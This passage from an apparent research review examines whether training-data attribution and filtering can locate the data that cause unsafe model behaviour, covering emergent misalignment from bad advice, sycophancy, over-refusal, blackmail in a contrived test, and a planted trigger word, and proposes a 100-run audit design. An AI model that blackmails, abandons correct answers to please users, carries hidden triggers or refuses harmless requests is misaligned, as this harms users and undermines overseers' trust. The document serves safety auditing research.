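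It's less clear what produces the interaction. If each piece of bad advice strengthens the same persona, a few hundred pieces might be enough to establish it. Saturation on individual questions could also contribute, if some questions almost always produce a misaligned answer once the model has learned a little bad advice. The retraining results don't distinguish between these explanations, and Paulo and colleagues say their attribution method can't identify interactions between types of examples.

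These subsets had different effects, whereas simple redundancy would also make every large subset equivalent. Training on the most influential 10% gave a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than training on a random 10%, while the least influential 10% gave a rate about 20 points lower. Across ten groups ordered by influence score, the rate mostly fell as the score fell, though not at every step. This is good evidence that influence scores can rank groups of bad advice by their effect when a model trains on one group alone.

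The scores are much less informative about the effect of removing examples. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to 40%, but this drop doesn't measure how much misalignment those examples can cause. Training on the top-ranked tenth alone produced more misalignment than training on the full dataset. Even a model trained on a low-scoring 5% of the bad advice gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time.

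The rankings also depended on the model used to compute the scores. Filtering OLMo's data usually worked better with scores computed on OLMo than with scores from other models. For career and educational advice, scores from some pairs of models were negatively correlated, although scores from different seeds of one model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85.

### Sycophancy spread across neutral-looking pairs

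The probe method that worked on OLMo 2 failed on another behavior in OLMo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model answers a factual question correctly but changes its answer when the user objects. The rate of this behavior rose from about 12% before DPO to 32% afterward. Using the probe to remove as many as 60,000 of the about 260,000 preference pairs did not reduce the rate.

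The dataset had hardly any relevant examples to remove. Only 4% of its conversations had more than one turn, and a text search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. None of the 11 showed the model giving up a correct answer. Accepted responses were no more likely than rejected ones to endorse the user's position.

The preference data nevertheless caused the behavior. In nearly half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the accepted response and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected response. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, and training on the same pairs with the labels reversed gave 0.6%. Across 15 new pairings of models, the log of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the student's rate. Ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted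 responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did.

This is strong evidence that the cause is spread across the pairs, each of which carries a little information about how the two source models differ. It also helps explain why the filter failed here but not on OLMo 2, where the top-ranked pairs clearly rewarded compliance.

The evidence supports less redundancy than one of the paper's headline findings suggests. Blank and colleagues found that about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to match the original model's 32% sycophancy rate, and conclude that more than 70% of the dataset could be removed without affecting sycophancy. But they drew those pairs from the 125,000 with the large and small models, which have the strongest effect. Training on 60% of that group raised the rate by about 20 points, compared with about 23 for the whole group. If the effects were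 additive, the increase would have been about 14 points. The returns clearly diminish, but a random tenth of the pairs would not be enough, whereas a random twentieth was enough for bad advice.

### Ordinary assistant behaviors in OLMo 3

*Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, published by Rosser and Lee in July 2026, reported an even broader failure. Rosser and Lee took OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage that follows pretraining and concentrates on mathematics, code and instructions. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the developer's fine-tuning data, and looked for the source of seven behaviors. Three concerned style: using bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question, and telling users that their feelings are valid. The other four were referring to ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, being friendly to the Chinese government, and refusing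 harmful requests.

They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, probes, activation-based methods and a language model acting as a judge. Removing each method's top-ranked 10% and retraining generally worked no better than removing a random 10%, and removing 25% did little better. Only refusal changed clearly after filtering. Filtering with one probe appeared to remove references to ethical frameworks, but the retrained model had mostly failed to learn to act as an assistant.

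Only about 0.2% of the documents, or roughly 50, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Yet removing 2,500 documents chosen for their relevance to validating feelings did not make the model use such phrases less often.

Most of the behaviors also appeared when Rosser and Lee trained only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Bold formatting and validation of feelings were weaker, and refusal did not increase at all. Adding the top-ranked 25% of refusal documents to the coding data restored refusal. So refusal had a fairly concentrated cause, but for several other behaviors either of two separate subsets was enough, as would be expected if the data were redundant.

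They tested their methods on a mixture with a known source of harm, made of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method removed 6,000 of the 12,000 documents:

| Method | Share of bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
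| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed over two-thirds of the bad advice but reduced misalignment by only about a third. Each figure comes from 800 answers, so the 1.8-point gap between EK-FAC and random removal has a standard error of about 1.7 points from sampling alone and could easily be due to chance.

Redundancy can explain part of this result. Random removal took out half of the bad advice but left three-quarters of the misalignment, whereas a proportional effect would have left half. But redundancy can't explain why the activation method did better than EK-FAC after removing slightly less bad advice. Either the documents EK-FAC missed were especially influential, or the retrained models differed for some other reason, such as run-to-run noise. Counting the bad documents removed is therefore a poor substitute for retraining.

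Paulo and colleagues had more success with EK-FAC on a similar mixture of good and bad advice. Filtering with it worked at least as well as filtering with a harmfulness classifier that separated good from bad advice almost perfectly. They measured behavior by contrasting misaligned and aligned answers to the same question, which cancels features common to both. That difference might explain some of the disagreement.

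### Was the behavior already in the model?

Rosser and Lee suggest that fine-tuning mostly elicits an assistant persona that already exists after mid-training. The behaviors would belong to that persona, so almost any assistant-like data would bring them out together. Rosser and Lee also consider the rival explanation that fine-tuning teaches the behaviors through weak signals spread over all the data.

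They found some support for elicitation. Mid-training had already included instruction data related to the fine-tuning set. The model gave usable assistant answers 14.5% of the time before their fine-tuning and 49% afterward, so much of the measured change may come from the model giving usable answers more often. Starting the model's reasoning with the word "Okay" closed the gap for some behaviors without any training, but a reasonable gap remained for bold formatting, validation of feelings and refusal.

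When training started from a model that had not been through mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, as the elicitation account predicts, but it was still surprisingly weak. The model also developed mostly the same behaviors after longer training, so they didn't depend entirely on a persona from mid-training.

The result of Rosser and Lee's test of bold formatting is less certain. They stripped the bold markers from the training documents, and the retrained model used bold just as often. But one reader reported a quick replication in which removing bold from the right documents did reduce the model's use of it. The starting model in that replication also used bold far more often than in the original test. Differences in the questions or prompt format could explain these discrepancies.

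Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* gives a stronger reason to doubt that elicitation explains every case. The researchers fine-tuned the same pretrained Gemini model on the same 10,000 prompts, changing only which model had written the responses. Two traits, blackmail in a contrived test scenario and doubting that the year was 2026, persisted with responses from another Gemini model but not with those from OLMo's training data. If the traits had come only from the pretrained model, the source of the responses would not have mattered. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended more on the prompts. Because these models and behaviors differ from those Rosser and Lee studied, the result limits their explanation but does not refute it.

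### Replacing responses instead of deleting them

The same Google DeepMind experiments contain some of the clearest evidence of interaction. About 7% of the prompts led to responses that mentioned a date. The researchers varied the responses to these prompts and to the remaining 93% separately:

| Responses to date prompts | Responses to other prompts | Confusion about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | present |
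| Gemini | OLMo data | present |
| Prompts dropped | Gemini | present |
| OLMo data | Gemini | removed |
| OLMo data | OLMo data | removed |

Dropping the date prompts had almost no effect on the confusion, but replacing Gemini's responses to them removed it. Those responses were enough to produce the confusion, and so were Gemini's responses to the other prompts when the date prompts were missing, so the two groups are redundant, as in the earlier OR example. The same thing happened with blackmail when the 5% of prompts that led to role-play were dropped or had their responses replaced.

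Replacement can work because it supplies evidence against the behavior, whereas after deletion the remaining data can still produce it. The researchers don't know whether the behavior persists because of a persona or because other documents contain milder versions of it. Their results are preliminary, but they show a case in a real language model where redundancy in the data kept a removal experiment from revealing a cause.

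Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested replacing the responses in training examples chosen by influence functions. They fine-tuned four open models and measured how often each declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC scores to find the 2.5% of training examples predicted to encourage this behavior most and the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most. They then deleted each set, doubled its weight, or kept its instructions and replaced its responses.

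Deletion and doubling had weak, unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Trying other weights didn't produce a consistent relation between weight and behavior. Replacing the responses with ones that declined to answer worked much better. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined:

| Model | Original data | Rewrite random examples | Rewrite "encouraging" examples | Rewrite "discouraging" examples |
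|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting the selected examples worked better than rewriting random ones in every model, so the scores were useful for choosing which examples to rewrite. But rewriting the selected examples also made the models refuse some questions they should have answered. For OLMo 2 7B, the share of refusals that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68% after the "discouraging" examples were rewritten.

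The same approach worked less evenly for safety. These are scores for OLMo 2 7B on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where higher is safer and the original data gave 0.841:

| Change to 2.5% of the data | Examples predicted to encourage refusal | Examples predicted to discourage refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
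| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the examples that supposedly discourage refusal made the model slightly safer, the opposite of the prediction. On this test, rewriting examples could lower safety much more than raise it. On a separate benchmark of jailbreak prompts, rewriting examples to encourage refusal raised the score from 0.79 to 0.88, but the score for answering harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

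These experiments do not establish that deletion failed because of interactions between examples. Deleting 2.5% of the data is a small change and would have a small effect even if every example acted independently. Errors in the scores could also make the direction of the effect unpredictable. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting is a different intervention, which changes the gradient an example supplies. Its success therefore doesn't validate the removal effects that influence functions predict. Even random rewriting lowered the HarmBench score to 0.631, which suggests that a few responses that weaken refusal can have a large effect wherever they appear.

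### A planted behavior in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own responses during training and learns from the rewards they receive. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) found that this makes attribution harder, using a test called BehaviorTrace that is built around a planted behavior. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to produce the nonsense word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained "frobnitz". A short round of supervised training introduced the association, and then some responses containing the word received a bonus during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps. A correct attribution would identify the responses that received the bonus.

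Several gradient-based methods seemed to find them. But Nautiyal also ranked responses by the size of their training step's gradient alone, ignoring the behavior entirely. The table shows the share of the selected responses that had actually received the bonus:

| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the behavior | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
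| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Gradient size did as well because the algorithm learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. The planted bonus created such differences, which produced large gradients. Within the early steps that had trained the model, every method was close to chance. Each step had only one stored gradient for all its responses, so no method could separate them.

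Nautiyal then computed a gradient for each response separately, using newly generated responses. Most of these contained the planted word, so the probability the model assigned to each response predicted the behavior at least as well as the gradient methods did. After correcting for that, the probability of ranking a response with the word above one without it was 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 for the three seeds, where random ranking would give 0.5. Generating new responses from the second seed's model, without further training, lowered its result from 0.62 to 0.53. A single run could therefore have supported either conclusion. The gradient of the planted word itself gave a more consistent signal, but that may not help with a behavior such as sycophancy, which no single word identifies.

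The attribution scores could not reliably identify the responsible data, even though those data were concentrated and removable. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the rewarded responses and retraining lowered the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points across three seeds. Removing the same number of random responses had no effect in any seed.

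## What can a safety audit conclude from attribution scores?

Unlike the researcher who planted the nonsense word and knew which data to remove, an auditor usually has only attribution scores and must decide what they justify. The auditor might claim that certain data deserve inspection, that removing them would reduce a behavior by a stated amount, or that nothing in the dataset is responsible, and these claims need very different evidence.

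### "These data deserve inspection"

The easiest claim to support is that attribution scores help an auditor find documents worth reading, because a false alarm wastes only reading time. The scores just have to place relevant documents near the top more often than chance would. An auditor can check this without retraining the model by mixing the 100 highest-ranked documents with 100 random ones and giving them to a reader who doesn't know which are which. If the reader marks 30 of the top-ranked documents as relevant and only 3 of the random ones, the list is worth reading further.

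Attribution rankings depend heavily on the choice of method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. The methods relied on gradients, internal activations, text embeddings or shared words. Those that used the same kind of information agreed moderately about the full ranking, while those that used different kinds agreed little, and how much depended on the task. It therefore makes sense to read the top of at least two lists, one from gradients and one from similarity. The auditor should choose the methods before seeing any results, because with 12 rankings available it would be easy to find one that puts a suspected source near the top.

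### "Removing them will reduce the behavior by this much"

To state how much a set of training data changed a model's behavior, auditors need to retrain the model without that data. The sum of the linear attribution scores only predicts the result of retraining, and this prediction has often been wrong by a large factor.

The claim also has to specify the training recipe. If nothing replaces the deleted documents, the new model trains on less data, which can weaken a behavior whatever the documents contained. Removing the same amount of other data shows how much of the change comes from training on less data.

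To estimate how much removing some training data would change a model's behavior without running the removal, auditors need to know the prediction error on similar removals they have run. If predictions for ten whole-topic removals typically missed by 4 percentage points, a predicted fall of 3 points for an eleventh topic means very little.

### "Nothing in this dataset is responsible"

Even a perfectly accurate linear score near zero can't show that a dataset as a whole had little effect, because the score measures only the effect of removing a small part of the data and keeping the rest. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment with bad career advice, for example, a score near zero for a random fifth of the data would have been correct, although the whole dataset caused most of the misalignment.

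A near-zero score can also come from a mistake in the calculation. An early version of Nautiyal's software kept only the first 65,536 entries of each gradient. Those entries covered about 43 tokens of the model's vocabulary, not including the planted word, so the scores contained no information about it. The choice of target also affected the results. A target taken from places where the model had actually used the planted word had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.30 with the word's gradient in the three seeds, but a target taken from an artificial reply that began with the word had a similarity of zero or below. An auditor who used the artificial reply could have concluded that there was nothing to find.

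Reading every document would not be conclusive either. Google DeepMind lists subliminal learning as one possible reason why filters fail. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text written by another model with the same starting parameters, even if the text is unrelated to the trait.

Training a model without the whole dataset gives better evidence. For fine-tuning data, this model already exists because it is the model before fine-tuning. If it shows the behavior as often as the fine-tuned model, the dataset had no net effect. But harmful and protective documents could have canceled each other out, and a model that can't yet act as an assistant may not show the behavior at all. Fine-tuning on the same prompts, with every response replaced by one from an unrelated source, avoids the second problem.

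The auditor then has to show that the difference is small, which takes more runs than simply not detecting a difference. Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and the auditor wants to establish that the effect is below 2 points in either direction. Even if the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of success requires about 39 runs on the original data and 39 on the replacement. The result would apply only to the behavior measured. Neural networks have no equivalent of the certified bounds available for linear regression.

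### An audit of 20 groups with 100 runs

Suppose a model complied with 4% of a fixed set of harmful requests before fine-tuning and complies with 30% after. The auditor has the fine-tuning data and enough compute for 100 runs. At an hour each, the runs would take about four days on one machine.

The first step is to specify what is removed from the training data and how behavior is measured. Here, whole groups of training data are deleted without replacement, and behavior is measured as the average probability of complying.

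Next, the auditor divides the data into 20 groups by source and similarity. "Source" should include the model that wrote the responses, because both sycophancy in OLMo 3 and confusion about the date in Gemini depended on which model that was. Grouping by similarity keeps near copies in the same group, so the auditor removes them together. If near copies come from two sources, it's safer to merge those sources than to split the copies.

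| Purpose | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeats on the full mixture | 13 |
| Three Morris trajectories of 21 runs | 63 |
| Joint removal of the flagged groups, 12 seeds | 12 |
| Removal of random groups of the same total size, 12 seeds | 12 |
| Total | 100 |

An audit should start with repeated training runs, because they show how large an effect must be to stand out from run-to-run noise. Thirteen runs are enough to estimate the standard deviation of that noise to within about 20%.

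The Morris trajectories, which add or remove one group at a time starting from random sets, then give three effects per group. The average of the three has a standard error of about 2.5 points from noise alone. If the auditor flags every group whose average is at least 5 points in either direction, an irrelevant group has a 4% chance of being flagged. A group that always adds 10 points has a 98% chance, and one that always adds 5 points has a 50% chance. The auditor can also flag any group that has a high linear score or whose sampled documents look suspicious. This takes no extra runs, because the next step removes together all the groups flagged for raising compliance.

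The joint removal and the random removals both use new seeds, and each random removal removes a different set of unflagged groups. With 12 runs of each kind, the difference between the two has a standard error of 1.2 points, so the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 3.5 points.

Before these last 24 runs, the auditor records what the linear scores and the screening averages predict. The results might look like this:

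| Training data | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Full mixture | 30% |
| Without random groups | 29% |
| Without the four flagged groups | 12% |
| None (before fine-tuning) | 4% |

The auditor could then report that removing the four groups lowers compliance by 18 points, give or take 2.5, and that removing random groups lowers it by about 1. If the linear scores had predicted a fall of 5 points and the screening averages a fall of 11, the report should give both errors, 13 points and 7. The scores would have helped to find the groups, but the auditor should not use them to state the size of an untested removal's effect. The auditor can also compare each of the 12 random removals with its own prediction, but must subtract the noise variance from the squared errors.

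### What the 100 runs would miss

Three trajectories are too few to find redundancy reliably. Even without noise, there is a 23% chance that at least one of two interchangeable groups shows no effect in any trajectory. If the pair together adds 10 points and the noise is as above, the chance of flagging both is only about 25%. Flagging just one is worse, because the joint removal then leaves its substitute in the data, which makes the flagged group look harmless.

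With five interchangeable groups, there is a 54% chance that none of them shows any effect in the whole screen. The starting model's compliance rate can help an auditor notice this. If removing the flagged groups lowers compliance only from 30% to 28%, but the model was at 4% before fine-tuning, most of the cause is still in the data. Removing half of the groups at a time would be a sensible follow-up.

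The noise could also be much larger than 3 points. Nautiyal trained three models with identical settings, and the planted word appeared in 100%, 40% and 70% of test responses. If single runs vary that much, 12 seeds per side can reliably detect only differences of about 35 points or more. Twelve runs also have a 28% chance of missing a failure that occurs in one run in ten.

The budget also doesn't cover behaviors that nobody thought to measure. A model might respond dangerously only to a trigger phrase that the test prompts don't include, and then every group of training data would appear to have no effect.

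### Linear scores or a model judge?

Linear scores are attractive as a first filter because they rank every document for a chosen behavior without any retraining. Kowal and colleagues point out that gradient methods can run on the model before fine-tuning, so a developer can anticipate problems with the data. They also found that these methods work best when the behavior looks very different from the training data, as in emergent misalignment, where there is little similar text for a search to find.

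Paulo and colleagues provide some support for this. They scored bad advice with a rubric, and the scores correlated somewhat with influence, mainly through how wrong and how assertive the advice was. But filtering by rubric score changed misalignment less effectively than filtering by influence. They found no convincing explanation of what made some examples influential, so they could not have written better instructions for a judge.

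When people can describe the harmful data, a classifier or a language-model judge is usually the better choice. A judge was the only filter that eliminated misalignment in Rosser and Lee's test with risky financial advice. A judge also needs no access to the model's parameters and can give reasons that a person can check. However, it has little evidence of harm to detect when the documents look harmless, as with the preference pairs that made OLMo 3 sycophantic.

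An auditor could flag whatever either method finds and test the combined set by joint removal, without choosing between the methods in advance. If it matters which method was right, the auditor could test each method's selections separately, with 12 more runs per method.

### From small models and fine-tuning to pretraining

Nobody will repeat a frontier model's pretraining for an audit, so researchers usually substitute a proxy model, a much smaller model that they can train many times.

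There is good evidence that changes in training data affect the losses of small and large models in similar ways. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses on six tests. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally correlated strongly with those of models with 760 million, which used 175 times as much compute. On some tests, this held even though the small models did no better than guessing. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters, predicted the large models' losses less reliably on two question-answering tests.

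They also computed TRAK scores on small image classifiers and used them to predict the behavior of large ones. On ImageNet, using a proxy 1,000 times smaller lowered the linear datamodeling score only from 0.21 to 0.19. The proxy therefore added little error, but the TRAK scores were poor predictors even without it.

Proxy results can also depend on the training settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 125-million-parameter GPT-2 models on a web dataset and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original gave better results at one learning rate (the size of the training steps), but the stricter version gave better results at a slightly higher one.

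They explain such reversals with a single training step of size η, which changes the validation loss by approximately

−ηa + ½η²c.

Here a measures how well the training gradient lines up with the validation gradient, and c is the curvature of the validation loss along the step. Suppose dataset A has a = 1 and c = 10, while dataset B has a = 0.9 and c = 2. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0089. At η = 0.05, A lowers it by 0.0375 and B by 0.0425, so B is now better.

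One remedy is to train the proxy with a very small learning rate. This raised the rank correlation between the small model and a tuned model with 1 billion parameters to above 0.95 across 23 datasets. But it works by suppressing higher-order effects, including interactions, so in a safety audit it could hide those an auditor may be looking for.

Both papers compare losses on whole datasets, and these datasets differ from each other much more than a training set differs from the same set with one group removed. The papers don't show that a small model can be used to identify which documents make a large one comply with harmful requests. The results on bad advice give reason to doubt it, since influence scores from some pairs of models were negatively correlated. A small proxy model can therefore help decide which groups to test, but it can't establish how large a removal effect would be in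 a larger model. Testing proxies of two or three sizes would at least show whether the effect changes with scale.

Fine-tuning experiments have a different limitation, because they hold the pretrained model fixed. When Google DeepMind applied Gemini's supervised fine-tuning data to the pretrained model alone, the results suggested that most safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, with later reinforcement learning contributing little. This is encouraging for audits of fine-tuning data, because that data is small enough to retrain on, although the researchers caution against assuming that the result holds for other model families. But if pretraining data and fine-tuning data can each produce a behavior on its own, removing the fine-tuning data will have no effect on that behavior, and it would be wrong to conclude that the fine-tuning data is harmless.

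An auditor with access to a late pretraining checkpoint could continue training from it with and without a suspect group of documents. Comparing the two models would measure the effect of seeing those documents late in training, but both models would still have learned from any similar documents that came earlier.

### Training data in current audits

Developers look for the causes of unsafe behavior in their models' training, with mixed success. After Claude Mythos 5 showed biased reasoning in a cybersecurity incident, Anthropic investigated the model's training and could not identify a single root cause. Anthropic had similar difficulty with Claude 4, the first model family whose alignment it assessed during training. The assessment found several problems, but Anthropic writes that their causes were not initially clear.

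An auditor has to find a behavior before attributing it to training data, because attribution needs a measure of the behavior to explain. Much auditing research concentrates on this first step. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviors and gave an automated investigator various tools for finding those behaviors. The most effective tools used other models to write diverse prompts for the audited model, which requires no training data. Models that had learned their behavior from demonstrations were harder to audit than models that had learned it from synthetic documents.

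Goodfire's work on OLMo is closer to an outside audit of training data. It required access that included the preference data, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations (Ai2, 2026). Before a full training run, the researchers predicted changes in the model's behavior, including one that nobody would have thought to test: it would become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can't repeat this work on those models. Whoever trains a model can also manipulate its attribution scores, so an outside auditor should compute the scores independently and confirm them by retraining.

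The newest commitments on external audits come from a voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls: companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the controls, have an external auditor assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee oversee the process. The article mentions neither training data attribution nor access to training data for the auditor.

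In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies could therefore meet these commitments without an auditor computing an attribution score or retraining a model. But the accord calls for monitoring alignment during training, so a company could give its auditor the data and computing time for removal experiments.
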